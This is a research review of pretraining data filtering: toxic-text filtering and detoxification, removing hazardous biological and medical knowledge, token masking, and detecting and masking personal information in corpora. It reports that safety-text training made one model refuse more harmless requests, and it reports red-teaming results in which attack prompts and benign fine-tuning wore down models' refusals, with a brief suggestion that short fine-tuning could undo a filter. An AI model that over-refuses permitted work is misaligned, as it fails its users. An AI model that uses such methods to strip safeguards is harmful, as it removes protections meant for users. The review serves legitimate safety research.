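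Strong steering produced the lowest toxicity scores, but it also raised the models' loss. The 4chan model gave the correct next token only about 54% of its former probability, on a geometric average, and the C4-only model gave it 76%. It is fairer to compare treatments with similar effects on loss. Under medium steering, the 4chan model did much better on ToxiGen than the C4-only model did under strong steering, but slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts. Under weak steering, the 4chan model beat the C4-only model under medium steering on both tests, at a lower loss.

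The choice of steering could have favoured the hypothesis, because steering relies on the kind of clean direction that the extra toxic text is supposed to create. The DPO result removes most of this concern, since DPO doesn't use the probes and the benefit was still large. With supervised fine-tuning, the benefit was only about two points. Under strong steering, automatically generated attack prompts succeeded 38.5% of the time against the 4chan model and 46% against the other model. That difference is 15 prompts out of 200 and could be due to chance.

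Li and colleagues found that adding a large amount of concentrated abuse to the training data can make a small model easier to detoxify. They didn't show that removing the worst few per cent of a web crawl makes post-training harder, so they go too far in calling their work a definitive answer on whether to filter toxic text. Their baseline, C4, still contains some toxic pages, which means they didn't test a corpus without abuse. They also didn't test an ordinary crawl, where hate and violence are far rarer than in a corpus with 5% 4chan text, the smallest share they added.

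The effect may also be specific to toxicity. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) points out that abusive text consists largely of words that also occur in harmless text, so a model has to use context to distinguish the two. It can more easily recognise a technical subject that was filtered out of its corpus, because the words are unfamiliar.

### Deleting toxic and harmless sentences

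*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) provides the comparison that Longpre's team lacked, on a far smaller scale. BabyLM is a research challenge to build good models from about 100 million words. The Cambridge researchers used a small BabyLM model that resembles BERT, an older kind of language model that fills in missing words. One training run takes about 30 hours on a single graphics processor, so they could retrain the model on several versions of the corpus.

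Classifiers flagged 3.4% of the corpus's sentences as toxic or hateful. The team deleted all of these from one version of the corpus and the same number of harmless sentences from another. Both deletions slightly lowered the model's scores for grammar and world knowledge, by about the same amount. Deleting the toxic sentences reduced bias considerably, while deleting the harmless ones did not reduce it as much.

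The loss of ability therefore seems to come from having less text, and the reduction in bias from removing toxic text in particular. The finding about ability differs from what the C4 results suggest, perhaps because losing text does more harm when a model has only 100 million words to learn from.

The result doesn't contradict Li's, because the two teams measured different things. Trhlik and colleagues measured how often the model assigned a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to its counterpart, with 50% as the unbiased score. They didn't measure toxic output or put these models through post-training. They repeated a different experiment with four random seeds and saw only minor variation, but they don't report repeating the toxicity deletions. They recommend models of this size for exploration and say that findings still have to be confirmed in larger ones.

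### Rewriting in place of deletion

A developer who wants to keep the information in toxic text can rewrite it. Trhlik and colleagues had Llama 3.3 rewrite the flagged sentences without changing their meaning. The small model they trained on the rewritten text had slightly better abilities, but its bias fell much less than after deletion. They suspect that Llama's style and biases entered the corpus. Another possible reason is that a model can still learn a stereotype from a polite version of it.

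*Detoxification for LLM* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate method, HSPD. A language model is instructed to rewrite a toxic text, while a smaller model, which the team trained on hate speech, also predicts each next token. HSPD measures how far the two predictions differ (δ) and computes a strength α = ln(1 + δ) / (1 + ln(1 + δ)), which lies between 0 and 1. It then lowers the scores of the tokens that the hate-speech model favours most strongly compared with the first model. When α is larger, it lowers the scores of more tokens, and by more. HSPD produces several rewrites and keeps the one with the best combined score for low toxicity and closeness to the original meaning.

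The team fine-tuned GPT2-XL, a 2019 model from OpenAI, on hate speech rewritten in this way. They measured toxicity probability, the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations is toxic. It fell from 0.54 before fine-tuning to 0.18 after. The paper's abstract reports a smaller fall, from 0.42, because it starts from the score of the best rival methods. For abuse about disability, which the team had left out of the rewritten text, the score fell from 0.40 to 0.19. Fine-tuning on rewrites from a plain prompt, without the second model, only lowered the main score to 0.48.

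Part of the gain may come from repetitiveness. The variety of word pairs across the 25 continuations of a prompt fell by about half, from 0.43 to 0.22. A model that writes much the same thing 25 times has fewer chances to produce one toxic version, even if its average toxicity hasn't changed. Detoxify, the classifier that helped choose the rewrites, also scored the output. More importantly, Shao and colleagues propose HSPD for cleaning pretraining corpora, but they tested it only on base models that had already been trained on ordinary web text.

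*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) pretrained models on rewritten text. The study rated web pages for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on different mixtures of data. After post-training that included examples of refusals, all the models complied with almost no harmful requests. To test how durable the refusals were, the study fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a harmless set of school mathematics problems, and tried the harmful requests again.

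| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| All web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages rated 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten pages rated 1–3 | 33.6% |
| Plus refusals based on pages rated 4–5 | 25.1% |
| Plus moral lessons based on those refusals | 20.0% |

The model trained only on the safest pages did worst. Maini and colleagues think it never learned how to respond to harmful material because its training data contained none. This is plausible and fits Li's results, but it isn't the only possible explanation. Keeping only pages rated 0 is an extreme filter that also removes many harmless discussions of difficult subjects, and the team didn't test a milder one. The requests covered topics such as hacking and fraud as well as harassment, and complying with them isn't the same as producing toxic language.

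The best result came from keeping harmful text and labelling it. The team inserted a special marker at random points in unsafe passages during pretraining. As the model wrote an answer, a program repeatedly discarded the half of the candidate continuations that the marker was most likely to follow. Combined with the rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons, this reduced the success rate to 8.4%. When the team introduced the marker only in post-training, the rate was about 30%.

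Developers can also leave toxic text in place and weaken its influence before post-training. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) estimates which training tokens contribute most to toxic output and suppresses their effect during training. At best, toxicity was ten times lower than in untreated models and three times lower than with methods such as DPO.

### What remains after post-training

Filtering matters to users of a finished assistant only if its effect survives post-training. The most direct evidence is Li's DPO comparison, in which the model with more toxic text in its corpus ended up less toxic. Other work from 2026 provides indirect evidence.

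*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports on filtering out text about AI, since such text could teach a model to expect AI systems to misbehave. The filter brought small gains in base models, but after post-training the difference between filtered and unfiltered models largely disappeared. The effect of a toxicity filter might fade in the same way, but this experiment can't show that it does, because the filter didn't target abuse and both sets of models had also received extra text about well-behaved AI.

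*Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) examines whether the last text used in pretraining has a lasting effect. The team trained six copies of OLMo-2-1B, a partly trained model with a billion parameters, each on 500 million more tokens of a single kind of text. The kinds included ordinary web text, mathematics and "safety text", which combines harmful scenarios and unsafe draft answers with critiques of them. After the same supervised fine-tuning, all six copies refused harmful requests about equally often.

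The difference appeared in the next stage, when DPO for general helpfulness made the models refuse less as a side effect. The refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points in the web-text model and by 24.0 in the safety-text model. Reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task also lowered it, by 16.9 and 6.1 points respectively. The safety text had to come last, because putting filtered web text after it removed most of the protection. Web text from a different quality filter gave no protection by itself.

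This kind of protection may be impractical for large models. The 500 million tokens of safety text were about 1% of the training text up to that point. When Lu and colleagues added the same amount to a model already trained on four trillion tokens, the benefit shrank from 9.1 points to about 0.5. Restoring the 1% share would take about 40 billion tokens of safety text, but the team's collection has only 219 million. The safety-text model also refused more harmless requests, and there was at most a weak difference in how harmful the two models' answers were, as measured by a classifier. The safety-text model had kept more of its tendency to refuse, which doesn't make its language less toxic.

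None of these experiments establishes how a toxicity filter affects a large modern assistant. Longpre, Li, Maini, Lu and their colleagues all used models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, and only Li's team varied the amount of toxic text and then measured toxic output after post-training. A direct test would be to pretrain two large models, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text, and give both the same full post-training, but no such test appears to be public. For now, the evidence for filtering is strongest where people use a base model directly, as they can with open models such as Apertus.

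## How much does it matter if a filter misses some documents?

A filter that misses a few per cent of its target documents can leave a model with much of what the developer wanted to keep out, depending on the target. A model's knowledge of a subject declines gradually as the filter removes more documents about it, but a model can learn a phone number from a single missed page.

The best measurements come from experiments that try to keep a model from learning a technical subject, such as medicine. Researchers filter the documents with blocklists and thresholded classifiers, as they do for toxic text. But they can test the resulting model with questions that have right answers, whereas toxicity experiments rely on another imperfect classifier to score the model's output.

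### Removing a subject from the corpus

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to filter a branch of biology that could be misused out of pretraining data. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters, each on 550 billion tokens. To build a blocklist, they used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. The blocklist flagged every pretraining document that contained at least two of these terms, which was 8.4% of the documents. The stricter filter removed all the flagged documents, while the milder one kept those that a classifier judged harmless.

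| Filter | Target subject, multiple choice | Target subject, no options shown | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist, then classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

Both filters lowered the model's score on the target subject to about 25%, the same as guessing, when it had to rate each answer without seeing the others, and they hardly changed its general ability. On multiple-choice questions, the filtered models stayed ten points above chance. Some of that margin may come from test-taking skill, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original version of the test. The team had dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, but some clues may remain.

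*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) removed text about weapons of mass destruction and reported a 33% relative reduction on a test of harmful knowledge, with no significant loss on general tests. The 33% measures the model's lead over guessing, which shrank from 8.7 points to 5.8 as accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. By the same measure, O'Brien's blocklist reduced the multiple-choice score by 42%, so the two results are closer than they first appear.

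Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier's test score can be a poor guide to its effect on a model. They compared classifiers by F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R). Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions, scored 0.96, and a much smaller model trained for the task scored 0.94. But when they added the Claude classifier as a second step after the smaller one, the model pretrained on the filtered data had slightly more knowledge of the harmful subject than one pretrained on unfiltered data. This is probably because the documents used to test the classifiers were written by a language model and differed from real web pages.

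### Masking single tokens

Deleting whole documents discards useful text when only a few sentences are on the target subject. For example, if an article about water-saving farms mentions food poisoning once, a document filter for medical content must either keep that sentence or delete the whole article.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* describes a way to avoid this choice. A classifier scores every token using the text on both sides, because a word like "virus" can refer to an illness or a computer program. Training then minimises −Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where mₜ is 0 for a flagged token and 1 otherwise. Flagged tokens remain in the model's context, but the model isn't trained to predict them. A stricter version, called removal, also replaces each flagged token with a marker, so the token doesn't appear in the context either.

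The researchers tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology, in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. At every filtering strength they tried, masking tokens damaged biology less than dropping documents for the same loss of medical ability. In their largest model, token removal reduced medical ability to the level an unfiltered model would reach with about 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering.

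Token filtering, however, is sensitive to errors. The classifier's labels already differed from the reference labels for 11% of tokens. When the researchers flipped some labels at random, even a small rise in the error rate made the filter much less effective, though further rises did less additional damage. Real errors are less evenly spread than random ones. A classifier that consistently overlooks one branch of medicine would leave the model's knowledge of that branch largely intact, even if its overall error rate were low.

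### Choosing which errors to accept

A developer can compensate for a weak classifier by lowering its threshold, but the filter then removes more harmless text. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) gives figures for this trade-off from an ordinary filter for medical documents. The table applies those figures to a corpus with 1,000 medical documents. The precision in the middle row follows from the classifier's F1 of 0.78.

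| Aim of the threshold | Recall | Precision | Medical documents left in | Other documents removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few false alarms | 51% | 94% | 490 | 33 |
| Best F1 | 85% | 72% | 150 | 330 |
| Few misses | 99% | 45% | 10 | 1,210 |

F1 weights missed documents and wrongly removed ones equally. The threshold with the best F1 therefore leaves 15% of medical documents, or 150, in the corpus. To catch 140 of those, the developer must also delete about 880 more harmless documents, or about six for each medical one. Glarou and Jaggi accepted these extra deletions for their baseline, which removed 20% of all tokens.

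*Alignment Pretraining* made the same choice, using a blocklist that flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data in order to catch nearly all negative portrayals of AI. Such a crude filter suits an experiment, where a clean comparison matters more than lost text, but the paper warns that it is probably unsuitable for production models.

Removing more text doesn't always remove much more knowledge. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Wikipedia and tried to exclude biology. When they deleted only the articles labelled as biology, the model predicted biology text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 5% of the computation. Also deleting articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science lowered this figure only to 4%, but it lowered the equivalent figure for those neighbouring subjects from 93% to 33%.

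### Why a few missed documents restore so much

The first examples of something teach a model far more than later ones. Marosi and Antal measured this in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026), using models trained to predict the next move in recorded chess games. When a king is in check, only moves that end the check are legal. They masked a share of these replies from the loss and measured how strongly each model favoured legal replies over moves that left the king in check.

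In their results, the odds of a legal reply closely fit a weighted average of O₁, the odds in a model trained on all the examples, and O₀, the odds in one trained on none, both at the same level of general skill. If a fraction f of the examples remains, the predicted odds are f·O₁ + (1 − f)·O₀. Suppose the model trained on all the examples chooses a legal reply 99% of the time (odds of 99) and the one trained on none does so 60% of the time (odds of 1.5). The formula then gives 71% with 1% of the examples left, 82% with 3%, and 94% with 15%.

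If medical knowledge followed this rule, a filter set for the best F1 would barely affect a well-learned fact. The rule also held fairly well for country capitals in a seven-billion-parameter model, but for several other skills it worked only after the researchers adjusted it to the data, so it is more useful for explaining results than for predicting them.

Marosi and Antal also tested a filter on a larger subject. They removed 97% of the text about the programming language Rust from the corpus of another seven-billion-parameter model. The model still predicted Rust terms correctly 52% of the time, compared with 76% for an unfiltered model of the same general skill. It lost more of its ability to write Rust, with 18% of its programs compiling, compared with 45% for the unfiltered model.

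Shilov and colleagues saw a similar effect in a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They filtered out the Spanish, but the model's grasp of the language recovered quickly when the filter missed even a small share of it. A small percentage of a huge corpus can be a lot of text. Here, one per cent of the Spanish was about seven million tokens of simple sentences.

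Models also learn from documents that no filter would flag. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up basic French from phrases quoted on English pages, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. Marosi and Antal's chess models learned something about escaping check even from games in which no check occurred. This indirect learning was equivalent to as much as about 15% of the direct examples early in training, but only about 1.5% in better-trained models. If a filter misses 1% of examples, the missed examples therefore make little difference to a weak model, but in a strong one they add about two-thirds as much as all the indirect learning.

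Missed documents also make the knowledge easier to restore later. Chess models trained on data that still contained 3% of the examples of a skill needed only a quarter as much further training to acquire it as models trained on data with none.

One possible remedy is to make training more tolerant of misses. Shilov and colleagues reserved a small part of the model for the target subject, let flagged documents change only that part, and deleted it after training. Documents that the classifier missed tended to affect the same part. When Spanish was the target and 144 million tokens of it went unflagged, the model retained only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from about one million tokens. The method used about 5% more computation, and they have tried it only on models far smaller than commercial ones.

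### Information supplied in the prompt

Even a perfect filter limits only what a model can recall without outside information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Their filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract, because they could still read and reason about a subject that had been filtered out of their training data. An assistant that can search the web may likewise find a page that the filter removed.

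Post-training can partly close this gap. After circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of a chosen subject, the filtered models resisted answering even when given the abstract. But no combination of defences worked when the researchers both trained a model further on the subject and supplied the text.

### What carries over to abuse and personal details

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for tendencies such as toxicity. A model can learn a technical fact only from the few documents that contain or imply it, so removing most of them leaves little to learn from. Writing abusive text takes no special knowledge, which would help explain why removing the most toxic 5% of C4 barely changed how often models wrote toxic text.

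Glarou and Jaggi's results suggest that a model can quickly relearn a style that was filtered out. After filtering, their largest model needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly 0.0005% of its original training text, to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The smaller models for which they report the comparison answered medical questions no better at that point than before the extra training. They had apparently learned how medical papers are written, but not much medicine. By contrast, O'Brien's filtered models resisted 300 million tokens of further training when tested on their knowledge of the facts. If abuse behaves like a style, a user could undo a toxicity filter by briefly training the model on a small collection of abusive posts, though neither team tested this.

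A phone number is a fact that a model can't work out from the rest of the corpus. Removing every copy therefore removes the fact, but one missed copy may be enough for the model to memorise it. None of these experiments tested a single personal detail, but simple arithmetic shows the difficulty. If a filter has recall r and a number appears on k pages, the chance of catching every copy is rᵏ, assuming that misses are independent. For a number on ten pages, that chance is 90% if recall is 99%, but 20% if recall is 85%. In practice, misses are likely to cluster, because a filter that fails to recognise a number in an unusual format will probably miss it on every page that uses that format.

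## How is personal information found and masked, and how much is missed?

Developers who mask personal information in a pretraining corpus mostly rely on text patterns, which find email addresses well but can't find names or home addresses. Trained models can look for all of these, but they may miss far more in real documents than in the synthetic ones their makers test them on. OpenAI's Privacy Filter caught 98% of the personal information in a synthetic benchmark, but only 72% and 33% in two independent tests on hospital notes.

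### What a detector has to recognise

Some personal information has a fixed format, so a program can recognise it without using the rest of the sentence. An email address has an @ sign followed by a domain name, and an IP address usually consists of four numbers between 0 and 255. An IBAN, the international form of a bank account number, begins with a country code and two check digits.

Recognizing names and postal addresses requires context, since "Jordan" can be a first name, a surname or a country. Even a word that is clearly a name may not be private. Savkin, Ionov and Konovalov (2025) point out in *SPY* that a sentence naming the chief executive of Microsoft reveals nothing private, unlike one that gives an ordinary person's name and home address.

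Other facts identify someone only in combination. Latanya Sweeney, a privacy researcher, concluded in 2000 that gender, date of birth and postal code together could identify 87% of people in the United States. A detector that judges each item separately is unlikely to flag a gender. Sensitive facts about people, such as their illnesses, may have no fixed format. *Detecting Sensitive Personal Information in Japanese Pre-Training Corpora for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers have paid comparatively little attention to finding such facts in whole corpora.

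### Text patterns

A regular expression is a pattern that describes a set of strings. Subramani, Luccioni and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Personal Information in Training Corpora*, searched for US phone numbers with this one, slightly simplified:

`\(?\d{3}\)?[-. ]*\d{3}[-. ]?\d{4}`

In this notation, `\d{3}` means three digits, and square brackets list the characters allowed at that point. A question mark makes the item before it optional, and an asterisk allows any number of repeats. The pattern matches three digits, optionally in round brackets, then three more and then four, with or without hyphens, full stops or spaces between the groups.

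The phone number pattern correctly matches (212) 555-0147. It also matches 2147483647, the largest whole number many programs can store, which is common in code and programming advice. It misses the French number 01 99 00 12 34, because French writers group digits in pairs and the pattern needs three digits in a row.

Extra rules can remove some false matches. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, reject a phone number if another digit follows it, if its area code doesn't exist, or if a word such as "isbn" or "patent" appears in the 20 characters before it. They also keep a list of numbers known to be false matches, including 2147483647. They ran their detectors on the Pile and checked a sample of the matches by hand. Their estimates imply that 77% of the email matches, 57% of the IP address matches and only 22% of the phone number matches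 were real.

Subramani, Ghate and Diab were trying to improve on the patterns from *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), a study of the contents of large corpora. Its researchers had already revised their phone pattern for better precision, which they estimated from up to 100 matches per corpus. When Subramani, Ghate and Diab tested the pattern on the Pile, almost none of its matches were phone numbers. Dolma's developers used the same detectors, so many of the "phone numbers" they masked may have been something else, although Dolma contains a different mix of text.

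### Name recognisers and Presidio

A named-entity recogniser is a model trained on text in which annotators have marked the names of people, places and organisations. It uses the surrounding words to label each token as the start of a name, the continuation of one, or neither. Presidio, a free tool from Microsoft, combines such a recogniser with regular expressions and other rules.

Subramani and colleagues ran Presidio and their own regular expressions over all 365 million documents in C4. They checked 200 random matches for each method and type of information.

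| Type | Presidio: matches in C4 | Presidio: precision | Regular expressions: precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 9.1 million | 99% | 74.5% |
| IBAN | 4,777 | 98.5% | 7.5% |
| Phone number | 19.6 million | 95.5% | 67.5% |
| Name | 1.4 billion | 52% | – |
| IP address | 1.9 million | 26% | 38.5% |
| Credit card number | 61,405 | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| US bank account number | 7.1 million | 0.5% | – |
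| US social security number | 2.4 million | 0% | 0% |

The gap for IBANs is large because only Presidio tested their checksum. To check an IBAN, a program moves the first four characters to the end, turns the letters into numbers and confirms that dividing the result by 97 leaves a remainder of 1. About one random string in 97 passes this test, compared with one random number in ten for the credit card checksum.

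None of the 200 matches labelled as social security numbers was one, but many such matches were phone numbers or other personal details, so masking them would still have removed private information. Other errors were software faults. For example, Presidio often labelled a single colon as an IP address.

These figures don't measure recall, because nobody had marked all the personal information in C4. However, Presidio found about one email address for every 40 documents in C4, while Dolma's developers reported masking personal information in only 0.02% of documents. The two corpora differ, but a gap this large suggests that Dolma's filter missed many addresses or that the reported share is too low.

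Presidio also doesn't distinguish private names from public ones. Savkin and colleagues tested it on about 8,700 synthetic medical and legal questions, counting only details about the person asking as personal. Presidio found about 80% of the askers' names, but these made up only 18% of the names it flagged. The 18% figure understates Presidio's usefulness to a developer who also wants to protect other private people mentioned in a text. Still, a detector can learn the distinction. A model that the team trained on one of the two subjects and tested on the other reached 87% precision and about 90% recall on names.

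False matches on names can also remove medical knowledge, because many diseases, such as Parkinson's, are named after doctors. Presidio removed 39.6% of such terms from a set of invented clinical notes, according to *Generating Diverse and Verified Synthetic Clinical Notes with Labels by Construction* (2026).

### Trained classifiers and Privacy Filter

A more specialised approach is to train a token classifier on examples of personal information. StarPII, from the open research project BigCode, is a classifier of this kind for computer code, and it works badly on other text. Singh and Narayanan (2025), in *Unmasking the Reality of PII Masking Models*, tested it on texts that a language model had written around invented details. Among the simplest texts, StarPII found nothing in 54% of those that named the type of detail, as in "zip code 209011", and in 91% of those that gave only the number.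 Presidio found nothing in 3% and 12% respectively. Presidio often assigned the wrong type, but for masking that matters less than missing the detail.

OpenAI's Privacy Filter is meant for a wider range of text. In August 2025, eight months before this release, OpenAI (2025) described a tool of the same name for masking its training data, but gave no error rates. According to the model card from OpenAI (2026), Privacy Filter began as a small language model that predicted the next token. The developers then replaced its output layer with one that assigns labels, and let each token draw on the 128 tokens on either side of it. The model has 1.5 billion parameters but uses 50 million of them for any one token, so it can run on a laptop.

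The model looks for eight categories: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web or IP addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. Except for account numbers and secrets, it should flag only items that belong to or identify a private person. It chooses from 33 labels for each token. One label marks ordinary text, and each category has four, for the beginning, inside and end of an item and for an item of one token. A final step selects the most probable sequence of labels that is consistent, so that an "end" label, for example, can't appear without a "beginning" label before it. Users can adjust this step to favour recall or precision.

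On PII-Masking-300k, a synthetic benchmark in six European languages, Privacy Filter had 94% precision and 98% recall per token, for an F1 of 96%. It scored 92.6% when an item counted only if its boundaries were exact. OpenAI then used another model to look for personal details that Privacy Filter had flagged but the benchmark had left unlabelled. Excluding about 10,000 of these raised the token F1 to 97.4%.

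OpenAI's other tests, also on synthetic text, show clearer weaknesses. In 13 further languages, F1 ranged from 76% for Hausa to 93% for Portuguese. Recall for English phone numbers was 92% when a clue such as "my home number" came before the number, 57% when the clue came after it and 32% when there was none. Recall for addresses was only 41%, even when the clue came first. The developers also disguised personal details in ways people use online. The model caught 98% of email and web addresses written with "[dot]" or similar, but only 67% of items with digits spelled out as words. When line breaks split an item, more than half of what the model flagged was wrong.

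*OpenAI Privacy Filter* (Uppala, 2026) tests the model of that name on 32 public datasets. On most of the synthetic datasets other than OpenAI's main benchmark, precision was between 31% and 54% and recall between 70% and 84%. For people's names in general text, F1 was 40% in English, 4% in Persian and 3% in Ukrainian. The English score may be low because many people named in such text are public figures, whom the model should ignore, but that doesn't readily explain why the Persian and Ukrainian scores are so much lower.

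### Tests on real documents

The best tests on real text come from hospitals, which need to remove patients' details before researchers can use their notes. Hellemans, Stroobants and colleagues (2026), in *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data*, used 300 notes from a Belgian hospital in which two physicians had marked every identifying detail. Burkin (2026), in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, used American nursing notes and discharge summaries in which realistic fake details replaced the patients' real ones, as well as a set of entirely synthetic search queries.

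| Text | Tested by | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| PII-Masking-300k, synthetic | OpenAI | 98% | 94% |
| Medical and legal questions, synthetic | OpenAI | 80% | 41% |
| Clinical search queries, synthetic | Burkin | 70% | 97% |
| Dutch hospital notes, real | Hellemans and colleagues | 72% | – |
| Nursing notes, real with invented details | Burkin | 33% | 59% |
| Discharge summaries, real with invented details | Burkin | 29% | 96% |

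The rows aren't strictly comparable. OpenAI counted tokens, Hellemans counted characters, and Burkin counted an item as found if the model flagged any part of it. The hospital studies also define personal information more broadly. Hellemans included professions and organisations, and Burkin followed US health privacy rules, so some of the misses are details that Privacy Filter isn't meant to flag.

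Definitions can't explain the whole difference between synthetic and real text, though. GLiNER, another general detector, searched for the same types of detail in all of Burkin's tests, but found 99% of them in the synthetic queries and 77% in the nursing notes. The notes weren't impossibly hard, either. A rule-based program from 2008 found 96% of their details even without the lists of local names its developers had made for them, although they had developed its rules on the same collection. A small model that Hellemans trained on notes from the same hospital as the test set found 98.9%, about as many as each physician working alone.

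Synthetic benchmarks leave out much of what makes real text difficult. Generators tend to produce complete sentences with a clear clue next to each personal detail, whereas nurses use abbreviations that they expect colleagues to understand. Generators can also produce only the formats that their designers thought of. Synthetic passages are usually full of personal details, so they contain little text that a detector could flag by mistake. On 100 notes from a Belgian general practice, Privacy Filter removed 11.5% of the text that identified nobody. Clinical notes aren't typical of a web crawl either, and neither hospital study tested ordinary web pages.

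### Apertus and other large corpora

Developers of large corpora use much simpler methods than these. For Apertus, Hernández-Cano and colleagues masked only email addresses, IP addresses and IBANs. Names, phone numbers and home addresses stayed in the corpus unless another filter removed the page.

They applied none of the three patterns to code or mathematics, because too many of the matches would have been false. A software version such as 4.2.1.0, for example, has the same form as an IP address. But code contains real personal details too, and detectors designed for it can find many of them. *SantaCoder* (2023) reports a test on 400 labelled code files. Precision and recall were both above 90% for email addresses and above 80% for IP addresses. For secret keys, which give access to accounts, precision was almost 80% but recall was only slightly above 50%.

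The usual reason for relying on patterns is speed. Subramani, Ghate and Diab consider even Presidio too slow for a pretraining corpus. The best of Burkin's detectors used a language model with 26 billion parameters, which took 0.4 seconds per nursing note on one graphics card. At that rate, one card would need about 111,000 hours to process a billion short documents, and web pages are often longer. The small model from the Belgian hospital was about 600 times as fast as the language model in the same study. The makers of Dolma 3 nevertheless used language models to filter out personal information, according to *Detecting Sensitive Personal Information in Japanese Pre-Training Corpora for Large Language Models*.

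Having a large language model check its own findings can make it miss more personal information. When Burkin tried this, recall fell by about 25 percentage points because the model rejected many real personal details. The check worked better when it covered only items that a separate recogniser had flagged, and excluded places and organisations.

### What face blurring left in CommonPool

Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, audited CommonPool, a dataset of 12.8 billion captioned images collected from Common Crawl snapshots. To protect people's privacy, its developers had run a face detector on every image, and the standard download program blurs each face the detector found. In the developers' own evaluation, the detector had 90.5% recall and 75.9% precision.

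Even a recall of 90% leaves many misses at this scale. Hong and colleagues estimate that the detector missed at least 100 million images of real faces. Blurring faces also left other kinds of personal information exposed. They found credit card and passport numbers, and estimate that at least 136,000 images show people's résumés. A text corpus has the same weakness if its developers mask email addresses but leave the names, employers and home addresses next to them.

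Users could also turn the blurring off, because the dataset was a list of links and they downloaded the original images themselves. The published face locations made the faces easier to extract. A developer who distributes only the masked text avoids this problem, but publishing the positions of the masked items would help anyone who can still find the source page recover them.

### Deleting, masking and substituting

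Once a detector has flagged personal information, a developer can delete the whole document, mask the item or replace it with an invented one. Only deletion also removes details that the detector missed in the same document. It suits documents that contain little besides personal information. Subramani and colleagues examined the 100 documents in C4 with the most matches, each with at least 999. Thirty-one were lists of mobile phone numbers with their owners' full names, and eight were US voter lists with home addresses. But about 98% of the documents with any match had six or fewer, and deleting all of those would discard a lot of harmless text. It therefore makes sense to use a mixed rule like Dolma's, which masks the items on pages with five or fewer and deletes pages with more.

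Masking has the advantage of keeping the rest of the page, but the job title, town and family history around a masked name can still show who the person is. Any name that the detector missed also stands out, because a reader can assume that it's real. When the detector masks something that isn't personal information, the damage is limited because the marker shows that something is missing.

Replacing personal information with invented details hides missed items better than replacing it with markers. If a program replaces 95 of 100 names with invented ones, a reader can't tell which five are real. Researchers call this "hiding in plain sight". The text also reads naturally and has no markers that a model might learn to reproduce. However, a model can still memorise the real names that remain.

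However, substitution turns false matches into false statements. If a program mistakes the "Parkinson" in "Parkinson's disease" for a patient's name and replaces it with another surname, the text will name a disease that doesn't exist, where masking would only have left a gap. A made-up phone number may also belong to a real person, unless the program uses numbers reserved for fiction. Replacements also have to be consistent, or one person will look like several people on the same page.

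Dates can be difficult to mask consistently. The software from Hellemans and colleagues moves all of a patient's dates by the same number of days, so that the time between an operation and a relapse stays correct. When people had already marked the dates and ages, it handled 0.8% of them wrongly in hospital notes and 3.0% in notes from general practice, mostly because of unusual formats. When it had to find the items first, the failure rates were 3.4% and 6.0%. Even if the dates are shifted correctly, an outsider may be able to narrow down how far they have moved, because staff wrote 91% of the hospital's notes between Monday and Friday and the shifted notes may cluster on other days.

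## Does masking personal information protect people and satisfy privacy law?

A model can't memorise a phone number that has been masked throughout its training data. Masking does much less to stop a reader from identifying someone from the rest of a page, and it can't stop a model from inferring facts about a person. European regulators count masking in a developer's favour but don't treat it as proof that a corpus or model contains no personal data.

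### How one person's address exposes another's

Every detector misses some personal information, so the risk to what remains matters. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) found in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* that the risk to one email address depends on which other addresses are in the training text.

The researchers took real addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of emails from a collapsed US energy company, and inserted each one exactly once into Wikipedia passages. They then fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on those passages. To test for leaks, they gave the model 25,000 prompts, each ten tokens of random web text, and had it generate 256 more tokens for each. An address counted as extracted if it appeared in both the output and the training text. The prompts were unrelated to the owners of the addresses, so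 the test measures leaks to someone who isn't looking for a particular person.

In one experiment, the team trained ten models on text with 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the addresses. They extracted 283 addresses from the model trained on all of them, but only 57 from the one trained on half. Adding addresses also made those already in the text easier to extract. For the tenth of the addresses used to train all ten models, the number extracted rose by a factor of up to about 7.5. The counts are small, though. If each tenth contributed equally to the 283, about 28 came from this one, up from about four.

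These figures come from choosing each token at random from the model's 40 most probable next tokens. When the model always chose the most probable token, it revealed far fewer addresses, and the increase was less steep.

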